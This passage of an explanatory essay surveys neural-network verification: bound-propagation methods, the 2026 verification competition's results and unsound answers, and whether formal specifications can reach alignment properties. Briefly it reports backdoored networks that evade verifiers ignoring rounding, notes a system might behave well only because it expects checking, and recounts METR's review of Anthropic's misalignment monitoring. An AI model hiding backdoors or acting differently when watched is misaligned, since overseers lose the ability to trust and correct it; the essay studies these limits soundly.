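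The NP-completeness result still stands, because Katz and colleagues' proof never used the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open. Exponential lower bounds like the one above have lost their support, though they might still be true. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT, so using them on a network means translating the network into true-or-false variables. A network with N ReLUs can have about N² weights, so the translation may need N² variables or more, and 2^o(N²) steps can take longer than trying all 2^N combinations of ReLU states.

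Even a direct improvement might not help in practice. An algorithm that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would still take about 2^50,000 steps for a million variables. Verifiers also rarely encounter the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as in the NP-completeness proof, and four verifiers decided all of them.

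The refutation therefore affects the argument about verification more than the practice. Critics can no longer cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to expect verification to take exponential time. Those who hope AI will find better verification algorithms can point to a related problem where AI found a better algorithm, though that result doesn't automatically lead to a faster verifier.

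### Training for proofs, and faster bounds

In 2018 researchers made much larger networks verifiable by changing how they trained them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used the plain intervals of the worked example, which cost about as much as running the network twice. Their training loss was

L = κ · (error on the image) + (1 − κ) · (error in the worst case the intervals allow).

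Training began with κ = 1 and a distance of zero, so the network first learned the ordinary task. Then κ fell to 1/2 while the distance slowly grew. The results were worse without the gradual increase in distance.

Intervals are very loose on an ordinary network, but this training changes the network until they are tight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images at a distance of 8/255. An exact solver with ten minutes per image raised that only to 32.04%. The method was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds for one pass through a set of handwritten digits, compared with two minutes for a rival method that computed tighter bounds.

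Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on downscaled images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They certified 6.13% of the images at a distance of 1/255, well above the 0.1% that always giving the same answer would score. But the network classified only about 16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

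Other researchers tightened the bounds instead. The straight-line bounds in the worked example go back to work such as CROWN (2018) and are the basis of α,β-CROWN, whose Greek letters stand for two improvements. If a ReLU's input z may be positive or negative, αz is a valid lower bound on its output for every α from 0 to 1. The verifier can therefore start with any such slopes and adjust them step by step, much as training adjusts weights, to tighten the final bound.

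The β handles splits, and the worked example shows how. In the case where x1 − x2 is negative, the output is y = x1 + x2. Its lowest value over the whole square of inputs is 0.9, at the corner (0.7, 0.2). But that corner doesn't belong to this case, because there x1 is larger than x2. Throughout the case x2 − x1 is positive, so for any β of zero or more

y ≥ x1 + x2 − β(x2 − x1).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2·x1, which is at least 1.4. The verifier has used the condition that defines the case to raise the bound from 0.9 to 1.4, without solving a separate optimisation problem. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many cases at once. By 2021 verifiers combined linear bounds, branch and bound, and GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers of 2026 still do.

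Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that f gives most often. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and f gives the leading class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's answer can't change within a distance of

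σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 0.58.

A larger f only makes each of the thousands of runs take more compute, so smoothing works for networks that no other method can handle. But the guarantee covers g instead of f, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from samples. The distance also has a different meaning here, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, which limits the total change. A distance of 0.58 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image lets each value move by 2.7 of its 255 brightness steps, compared with 0.4 of a step over the 150,528 values of a full ImageNet picture.

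### The annual competition

Verifiers were hard to compare at first because researchers usually tested their own methods on a few networks they chose. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found no single best one. The fastest verifier depended on the network, the images and the distance, and some verifiers could not handle some kinds of network.

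The annual competition gives every verifier the same questions, or "instances", and cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, by Brix, Müller and colleagues, summarises the editions up to 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero.

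α,β-CROWN won. It decided 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A verifier written by an AI system came second with 3,108. The table shows how the winner did on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
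| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five verifiers decided every instance. The transformer classifiers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their instances. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and such a product is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. They were difficult even though they have only two or three layers and their designers replaced one standard component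 with another that is easier to verify.

The overall figure of 94% also doesn't show how concentrated the failures are. Of the 209 instances that the winner left undecided, 190 belong to five benchmarks, all of which test the local robustness of image classifiers, the question researchers have studied longest. The winner decided 77% of instances on those five benchmarks and more than 99% on the other 19.

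### Selection, time limits and tiny changes

Nearly a third of all instances come from the sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 units. Leaving it out lowers the winner's share from 94% to 91%. Scoring weights all benchmarks equally, so the number of instances in each doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect any total that someone quotes as a measure of progress.

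Selection can also make verifiers look worse than they are. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the organisers of the test sets removed images that a simple bound could already certify. A share of 80% on CIFAR-100 is therefore 80% of a deliberately difficult sample. The winning α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including these three, some with collaborators. The team therefore influences which problems the field works on, though this isn't obviously to its advantage, since the seven include the transformer benchmark.

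Participants vote on which regular benchmarks to include, and the set changes from year to year. The growth from 16 to 24 is therefore little evidence of what verifiers can do. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

One entrant, SuperSimple, is meant to show how much of the competition is easy. It runs a standard attack, then computes linear bounds without the splitting used in branch and bound. It decided 1,551 instances, or 46%, including 149 of 150 on a malware benchmark. On CIFAR-100, where the easy cases had been filtered out, it proved no instances while the winner proved 127, so branch and bound contributes a great deal on harder instances.

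The competition's time limits are short because the organisers pay for the computers. Most benchmarks get about six hours or less in total, which allows 20 seconds per instance for the sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100. An aircraft manufacturer could spend a week on one proof, so the competition may understate what is feasible for a single important question, although the exponential growth of search trees limits how much a longer run can add.

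The size of the permitted change matters at least as much. *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) reports results for networks that classify malware from images of its code. When the permitted change rose from 1/255 to 3/255, the certified share for the largest network fell from 88% to 67%, and one verifier's average time rose from 85 to 710 seconds.

Some results for large networks depend on changes far smaller than these. One of Johnson's examples adds a fixed noise pattern, multiplied by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, to the input of VGG16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the pattern's entries have size 1, the largest change is about 200,000 times smaller than one brightness step in an image with 8 bits per colour, so such a file couldn't record it. Another competition benchmark moves a camera by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition has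 only 18 VGG16 instances, which range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. Deciding all 18 is an engineering achievement, since the verifier has to carry bounds through 138 million weights, but it isn't evidence that VGG16 is robust to changes a person could see.

### Wrong answers

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. In 2026, the organisers marked at least one answer incorrect for eight of the 13 verifiers. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Most of Agate's errors seem to come from a late bug in how it wrote down counterexamples, which couldn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network.

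False proofs are more dangerous, and they are harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. If a property is false but nobody finds a counterexample, every verifier that "proved" it gets full points.

On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not reveal unsoundness. A program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its result here needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

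SobolBox searches for violations at well-spread sample points and reports a property as true if it finds none. Its developer says these answers are unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as verified and penalised the program twice, so some of the "proofs" in the published totals are test results.

Two benchmarks address this directly. One uses 3-SAT networks, for which the right answers are known. The other uses synthetic networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark. The organisers also tightened the rules for checking counterexamples, because rounding can put a network's output on different sides of a boundary in different programs.

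Rounding has been a weakness from the start. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards raised confidence but did not guarantee soundness. The lasting solution is to have verifiers output proofs that a small independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a certificate has to trust tens of thousands of lines of research software. One error in more than 3,000 answers is a good record for a research program, but it falls well short of what people usually mean by a mathematical guarantee, and an alignment guarantee would need to be more reliable still.

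### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy avoids some of these problems because it covers a whole test set at a fixed distance. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues and cover six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a successor to the 2018 interval method. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. The table compares the best certified accuracies among these networks with the best that Gowal and colleagues listed in 2018.

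| CIFAR-10 | 2018 standard | 2018 certified | 2026 standard | 2026 certified | 2026 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Distance 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

At the smaller distance, certified accuracy rose by 12 percentage points and standard accuracy by 15. At the larger distance, 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 3.5 points in eight years. That gain is larger than chance variation between test sets of 10,000 images would produce, but it is small for so much work. People barely notice even an 8/255 change to an image.

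The last column helps explain the difference. Even if every undecided image turned out to be robust, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy at 8/255 only from 35.49% to 36.83%. For the other uncertified images, either the network is already wrong or the verifier has found a nearby image that the network misclassifies. Going above 36.83% at this distance would require more robust networks.

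At 2/255 the verifier matters more. A wider version of the same network has a higher standard accuracy of 85.37% but a lower certified accuracy of 60.28%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, so nobody knows whether widening the network made it less robust or only harder to verify. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs ended without an answer, using about 35 days of computing at 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen warns that better training has limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computing to establish.

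Certified networks are also much less accurate on ordinary images. Standard training already reached 83% on CIFAR-10 in 2018, compared with 57% for the 2026 network certified at 8/255. The best uncertified defence that Gowal and colleagues mention withstood a strong attack at 8/255 on 47% of images, which is more than anyone in this comparison has certified since. A better attack might break that defence on some of those images, but a company that chose a certified network instead would give up a lot of accuracy in exchange for the guarantee.

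### Growth or standstill

Johnson, who helps to organise the competition, reads the record optimistically. He estimates that the number of neurons in verifiable networks has grown about tenfold a year since 2017, reaching hundreds of millions. If so, verification might catch up with much larger systems within a decade. Other results are encouraging too. The time needed for the ACAS Xu proofs fell from hours to seconds, an NP-complete problem turned out to be manageable in many practical cases, and networks trained for verification became far easier to verify.

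The tenfold figure depends on what one counts. VGG16 has 138 million parameters but only about 13.6 million ReLUs. Going from 300 ReLUs in 2017 to 13.6 million in the VGG16 benchmark of 2022 is growth of about 8.5 times a year, which is close to Johnson's estimate. But VGG16 was still the largest network in the competition in 2026, so the average over all nine years is about 3.3 times a year. Gowal and colleagues obtained a non-trivial result for 1.8 million hidden units in 2018, so most of the increase came in the first year, when researchers began to train networks for verification.

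Sceptics point out that certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely changed and that the verified networks are far smaller than the systems that alignment researchers worry about. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and 2.3 million times as many as the larger of the competition's transformer classifiers. The comparison with the classifier is more relevant because language models are also transformers. On this reading, eight years of work have produced strong guarantees only for small networks, small changes or inputs with few numbers.

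Both readings use correct figures. Network size does not decide between them, because a verifier can handle a very large network if the allowed change to the input is small enough. The total number of instances decided doesn't help much either, because the instances change every year.

The figures at 8/255 are more informative, but they count against only one part of the stepping-stone view, the idea that stronger properties follow naturally once the methods work. Local robustness is about the simplest property anyone could ask for, and after years of certified training the best network in the comparison has it for about a third of its test images. The figures don't show that the methods have stalled, because the verifier decides nearly every image at that distance. Goodfellow and Papernot's old question of whether a network can be both accurate and fully robust is still open, and a negative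 answer would explain the figures better than any weakness in verification.

The most useful figure for judging the methods themselves would be the share of transformer instances that verifiers decide at a fixed distance as the transformers grow. Verifiers now decide about 60% at a distance of 1/255 for networks with some 70,000 parameters. If they could do as well on transformers 100 times larger, with the same distance and filtering, Johnson's reading would gain support where it is now weakest. If the share fell sharply, results for ever larger image classifiers would do little to support that reading.

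## Whether the verified properties are moving toward the ones alignment needs

If robustness and alignment differ only in degree, researchers should be able to order properties from simple to demanding and write a formula for each, with the proofs getting harder along the way. If the two differ in kind, researchers should eventually reach a property they can't write a formula for, however good the verifiers are. For a formula to count, they also need a reason to think that proving it would settle what people wanted to know.

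### Robustness and human judgement

Local robustness requires class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for all x′ within ε of x. Even this formula sometimes conflicts with human judgement. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that some of the counterexamples were ambiguous images. In one, the verifier had altered a 0 until it also looked like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. This is a failure under the formula, although a careful person might have given the same answer.

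Inspection by hand found 79 such cases among 695 counterexamples (about 11%) for one digit network at ε = 0.03, and 35 among 615 (about 6%) for one photograph network. The paper gives the first percentage as 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.

Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a different specification:

for all x′ within ε of x: class(f(x′)) is in E(x).

For digits, E(x) is the set of labels that at least three of nine other classifiers give to the original image. Across three digit networks and two distances, the number of certified cases rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The new condition is closer to what people mean by a mistake, but it depends on nine trained networks as well as on geometry. Those networks misjudged 57 of the 695 counterexamples. So even at the simplest step in the progression, researchers who wanted a more faithful specification had to derive one from machine learning.

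### Rules that engineers wrote

Robustness refers only to distances between lists of numbers, whatever the numbers mean. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, contrast it with domain-specific properties, which rely on that meaning. The oldest examples are the ten rules for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. Katz and colleagues wrote it in 2017 in feet, radians and feet per second:

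if 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then the advice is not "clear of conflict".

The engineers knew which situations they cared about, and each input has a physical unit, so they could specify a whole region of inputs instead of choosing an example input and an arbitrary ε. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers in the 2026 competition proved the rule for 139 of the 186 pairs of rule and network and refuted it for the other 47. Not every failure is a design error, because the competition applies the first four rules to all 45 networks, including some that the original study left out.

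A proof of the third rule establishes exactly what the engineers wanted to check, but the rule covers only a single moment. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. Avoiding a collision would therefore depend mostly on advice given earlier.

Other rules compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity is the most common:

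for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A monotonicity rule makes sense for a network that estimates how many database records match a query, since a wider query can't match fewer records. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 questions in a set that combines such rules with limits on prediction error. But four verifiers found counterexamples to every one of 50 new monotonicity questions about the collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the rule behind these questions, so it's unclear whether the networks are flawed or the rule was too strict.

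Physical laws can supply conditions too. One benchmark checks networks that predict how to run an electrical grid for a given demand. The power entering each junction must match the power leaving it, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. The property is that the worst violation stays below a tolerance:

for all demands x in a set: violation(f(x)) ≤ t.

α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 such questions and refuted 6. The specification language of the time couldn't express the sines and cosines in the violation formula, so the benchmark's designers built the formula into the network.

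### Networks acting in a modelled environment

The next step is to prove what happens when a network's outputs affect its later inputs. Control engineers have a standard way to do this for a system that should settle at a target state. They look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of artificial energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If next(x) is the state that follows x when the controller is running, the main condition is

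for all x with 0 < V(x) < c: V(next(x)) < V(x).

If this holds, the system can never leave the region where V is below c. Under mild further conditions, it also approaches the target. The verifier checks only one time step, but the conclusion covers all later ones.

In a simple example, x is a drone's distance to one side of its target. Left alone, the drone drifts so that x grows by 10% each step. A network with two ReLUs adds the correction

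u = ReLU(−0.6x) − ReLU(0.6x) = −0.6x,

so next(x) = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. With V(x) = |x|, the energy halves at every step. |x| is itself ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the controller, the drift and V together form one ReLU network, and ordinary bound propagation applies. But if the real drift is 70% a step instead of 10%, then next(x) = 1.1x and the drone moves steadily away from its target. The proof is still correct about the model, which no longer describes the drone.

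The competition includes a more realistic version, in which a network controls a simulated quadrotor whose state is described by six numbers. A second small network approximates the physics. Each of the 80 questions covers a ring of states with c1 < V(x) < c2. Two verifiers decided all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other verifier proved any.

The benchmark cersyve asks for safety instead of stability. A network h marks out a set of states, those with h(x) ≤ 0, and the verifier has to show two things:

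for all x with h(x) ≤ 0: x breaks no safety constraint
for all x with h(x) ≤ 0: h(next(x)) ≤ 0

If the conditions hold, a system that starts in the set stays in it forever and never breaks a constraint. The conditions must hold throughout the modelled state space, not only near known examples, and the tasks have two to six state dimensions. Three verifiers decided all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six. Each task comes with one certificate network straight from initial training and one that its designers tuned further, which may explain the even split.

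These proofs have the same parts as the proposed proofs inside a world model, on a smaller scale. They are also good evidence that the gap is one of degree, because they use verifiers that researchers built mainly for robustness and the same type of computation.

Rounding still causes problems for verifiers. A new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, has 50 questions. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so Vibecheck must have reported a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN claimed to prove. Neither lost points, probably because of a new rule under which a counterexample that breaks a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a verifier that claims a proof.

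### From a road to a sentence

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses a proof to reduce a claim about a car to a question about a neural network. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures its distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. The network uses the current reading s and the previous reading s′ to compute a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The claim is that the car stays on the road as long as the wind speed changes by no more than 1 unit per time step.

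In the model, the car's next position is 2p − p′ + u plus the change in the wind, where p and p′ are its true current and previous positions. The network has only the readings, and sensor errors can put 2s − s′ off by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Suppose the network satisfies

|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| and |s′| are at most 3.25.

The next position is then less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is also below 3.25, and the same argument works for the following step.

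The network's inputs run from 0 to 1, so a reading of s metres becomes (s + 4)/8, and 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues' software does this conversion and produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each way of violating the inequality. The researchers proved the rest of the argument in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide every proof of this sort into three parts:

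1. The network has some property, stated about vectors.
2. Any network with that property does the right thing in real terms, once the program translates between real quantities and vectors.
3. Any component that does the right thing in real terms makes the whole program safe.

For the car, Marabou handles the first part, arithmetic handles the second, and Agda handles the third. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on algorithms for the first part and treated the languages that should connect all three as secondary. Researchers often write a property once for training and again for verification, with no guarantee that the two versions agree.

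The embedding gap arises in the second part. It causes no difficulty for the car, because every number from 0 to 1 stands for a position. Even a yes-or-no input is harder to handle. If 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no", the exact condition is that x equals 0 or 1, but every such input can double the number of cases to check. Most people therefore give the verifier the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with x = 0.97, an input that can never occur.

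Images are harder still, as the Verified AI agenda's 40-metre requirement on a car's detector showed. One competition benchmark replaces the undefined set of photographs with a trained image generator G. G takes a distance d and four numbers z that vary the scene, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle d ahead. A second network D estimates the distance from the picture. The property is

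for all d within a of d₀ and all z in a range: |D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ b,

with b slightly larger than a. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such questions and refuted 12. This comes close to the requirement on the detector, and it is a statement about distance instead of pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that G can draw. If G never draws fog, the proof doesn't cover fog.

### What the safeNLP certificates cover

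The safeNLP benchmark attempts the same for language. One of its two datasets, R-U-A-Robot, contains questions in which users ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. European law requires chatbots to answer this truthfully, so they have to recognise the question however the user words it. The other dataset concerns medical queries, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark turns a sentence into a verification problem:

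1. Software rewrites the sentence in several ways, by changing letters, swapping words or asking a language model for a paraphrase.
2. A model called Sentence-BERT converts each version into a vector, and the benchmark uses vectors of 30 numbers.
3. The smallest box that contains all these vectors becomes the input set.
4. The verifier examines a small classifier with 128 hidden units and tries to prove that

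for all z in the box: positive(z) > negative(z).

"Positive" here means that the sentence belongs to the class the chatbot has to recognise. Two verifiers decided all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662, so the benchmark is solved as a computing problem.

Suppose one of the 418 proofs shows that the classifier will recognise every version of the question "Are you a robot?" whose vector lies in the box. A user may word the question in a way that the software didn't generate, and that vector may lie outside the box. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so nobody has proved that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The classifier also only recognises the question, and whether the chatbot answers honestly depends on another part of the system.

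The 662 counterexamples are just as hard to interpret, because the competition accepts any vector in the box as a counterexample, whether or not a sentence produces it. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and two paraphrases had the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which each take one number from each paraphrase's vector. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a few dozen paraphrases can be near only a tiny fraction of them. So the results don't show how many of the 662 correspond to real questions that the classifier would miss.

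Smaller regions contain fewer meaningless vectors, but they contain fewer sentences too. Casadio warns in *ANTONIO* that some verification results for text give no more assurance than measuring accuracy. In the extreme case, where a region contains the vector of only one real sentence, a proof about the region tells us no more about real use than running the classifier on that sentence would. Casadio suggests building regions around several sentences, in shapes that fit them more closely than a box.

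*NLP Verification* (2024), the study behind the benchmark, proposes measuring the gap. Researchers use software to generate new rewordings and count how many fall inside the verified regions. If 90 out of 100 do, the regions are probably useful. But this replaces the second part of the proof with a measured frequency, which relies on the usual assumption that later users will word their questions much as the software did.

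At this point, progress requires a proof that links vectors to meanings, and researchers would first need a formal account of meaning to write one. Faster verifiers wouldn't help, because the networks are tiny and every question has an answer.

### Certificates for language models

One way to narrow the gap is to list the permitted changes to a text. If each word in a ten-word sentence may stay the same or change to one of five substitutes, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sentences. The property is

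for all sentences t in the list: class(f(t)) = class(f(original)).

This input set is exact. The verifier can enclose the corresponding vectors in a larger shape. Any extra vectors may make a proof fail, but a successful proof still covers every listed sentence. Somebody has to judge meaning only when choosing which substitutes to allow.

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies verification to fairness in transformer models, where fairness means that an answer shouldn't depend on, for example, whether a text uses male or female words. It encloses the changed vectors in zonotopes, which are like boxes with slanted sides and can represent numbers that vary together. *Veriphi* (2026) studies classifiers under small changes to a text's vector. It spends a few seconds looking for a counterexample and, if it finds none, uses α,β-CROWN to look for a proof. Because it changes vectors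 directly, the embedding gap affects its counterexamples too.

Both works certify models that return a label, but many systems also write text. *SoK* describes fact-checking systems in which one component judges whether a passage supports a claim and a language model then writes the justification. A certificate for the first component covers its verdict on a declared set of inputs, but not the justification.

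BEAVER, a system that *Veriphi* describes briefly, does deal with generated text. It handles constraints that are prefix-closed, which means that if a finished text satisfies the constraint, so does every beginning of it. "The reply never contains the command to delete a directory" is one example, because nothing written later can undo a violation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can explore possible replies and add up their probabilities without sampling. Suppose that, for one prompt, it has found finished replies that obey the constraint with a total probability of 0.63, and beginnings that already break it with a total of 0.05. Then

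0.63 ≤ P(the reply obeys the constraint) ≤ 0.95.

The remaining 0.32 belongs to unfinished replies. Extending those replies tightens the bounds, much as splitting cases does in branch and bound. The program never has to bound the values inside the network, so a larger model only increases the computation each step needs.

This is similar in form to the probabilistic kind of alignment guarantee. But each calculation covers one prompt, and nobody can list all the prompts a deployed model will receive. Sampling prompts would bring back the weakness of ordinary testing. Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, already offer probabilistic guarantees based on sampled data for networks too large for their other methods.

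The constraint must also be something that a program can check in an unfinished text. "The reply contains the words 'I am an AI'" isn't prefix-closed, because the first few words of a reply don't satisfy it yet. But its negation is prefix-closed, so a search could still bound the probability that the words appear. The search couldn't bound the probability that the user ends up with a true belief. The reply "You're wrong to think I am an AI" contains the right words and would mislead most readers.

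### Harm, honesty and intent

No accepted formal condition exists for harm, honesty or intent. People can still write formulas that look like candidates. The 2026 version of VNN-LIB, the language in which most researchers write specifications, can refer to values inside a network, as Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). Let z(x) be the list of values in one layer when a model answers a yes-or-no question x. Suppose researchers have found weights w for which the weighted sum w·z(x) seems to be negative when the model "believes" that the answer is no. Honesty might then be

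for all x in X: if w·z(x) < 0, then yes(x) < no(x).

The formula contains only sums and comparisons, so existing verifiers could try to prove it for a small enough network and a simple enough X. But the proof would be about w·z(x), and researchers would still have to show that this number tracks what the model believes. It might instead track what a typical writer would say, or the model might represent the same fact differently in situations the researchers didn't examine. This is another case of the embedding gap, here inside the network. An honest answer to a yes-or-no question can also mislead, for instance by leaving out what the user most needs to know.

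Verifying that a system avoids harm would require a world model, and for general-purpose systems nobody has equations like those that made verification tractable for the car and the quadrotor. Intent is even harder to verify, because a system that shares its users' aims and one that only expects someone to check its work may give identical outputs wherever the specification applies.

So safety arguments for the most capable models rest on other grounds. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident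 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on tests having found the abilities that matter. A certificate for a fixed network has neither weakness, which is a good reason to want one. But it's hard to see how any of the certificates described above would have changed METR's judgement. METR needed evidence about how general-purpose models behave when the stakes are high, and nobody has a formula describing that behaviour for a verifier to check.

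### Better languages or existing equations

Some of the progress beyond robustness may come from better ways of writing specifications. The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness formula that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language also had no formal definition, and according to Roy and colleagues, different verifiers accepted incompatible versions of it.

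Version 2.0 has a precise grammar and a mathematical definition of what each specification means, which its designers checked for consistency in Agda. A specification can now mention several networks, several copies of one network, networks with more than one input or output, and hidden layers. Global robustness, for example, needs two copies of the same network:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

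Previously, researchers could check such properties by merging the copies into one large network, but the verifier then treated the two identical halves as unrelated and couldn't reuse bounds from one for the other. The merged network also differed from the one people would run.

The new language also makes authors declare which kind of numbers they mean. If they choose "real", they explicitly allow the verifier to ignore rounding and accept that the result may be unsound. Cordeiro and colleagues report that other researchers have built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. There is still no full account of what a network computes, because ONNX, the file format for the networks themselves, has no formal definition.

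Every VNN-LIB 2.0 specification is still a list of conditions on numbers, and a proof shows that no input satisfies them. The language can't directly express "for every state of the road, there is some action that keeps the car safe", because this has a "there is" inside a "for every", so the user has to supply a controller that chooses the action. The language also has no built-in way to express probability or unlimited time, so users must reduce claims about either to conditions on numbers, as they do for time with Lyapunov functions.

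Only 4 of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, with 200 of the 3,618 questions, needed the new language, which is a rough measure of how much it has contributed. All 24 regular benchmarks also had a version in the old language. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks discussed here, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Source of the condition | Proved | Refuted | Needs VNN-LIB 2.0 |
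|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance rules | Aircraft engineers | 139 | 47 | No |
| Electrical grid limits | Physics and equipment limits | 62 | 6 | No |
| Quadrotor stability | Control theory | 68 | 12 | No |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | Control theory | 6 | 6 | No |
| Distance in generated images | Distance given to the generator | 8 | 12 | No |
| Reworded sentences (safeNLP) | Software that rewrites text | 418 | 662 | No |
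| Adaptive cruise control | Not described | 34 | 16 | Yes |
| Monotonic collision avoidance | Not described | 0 | 50 | Yes |

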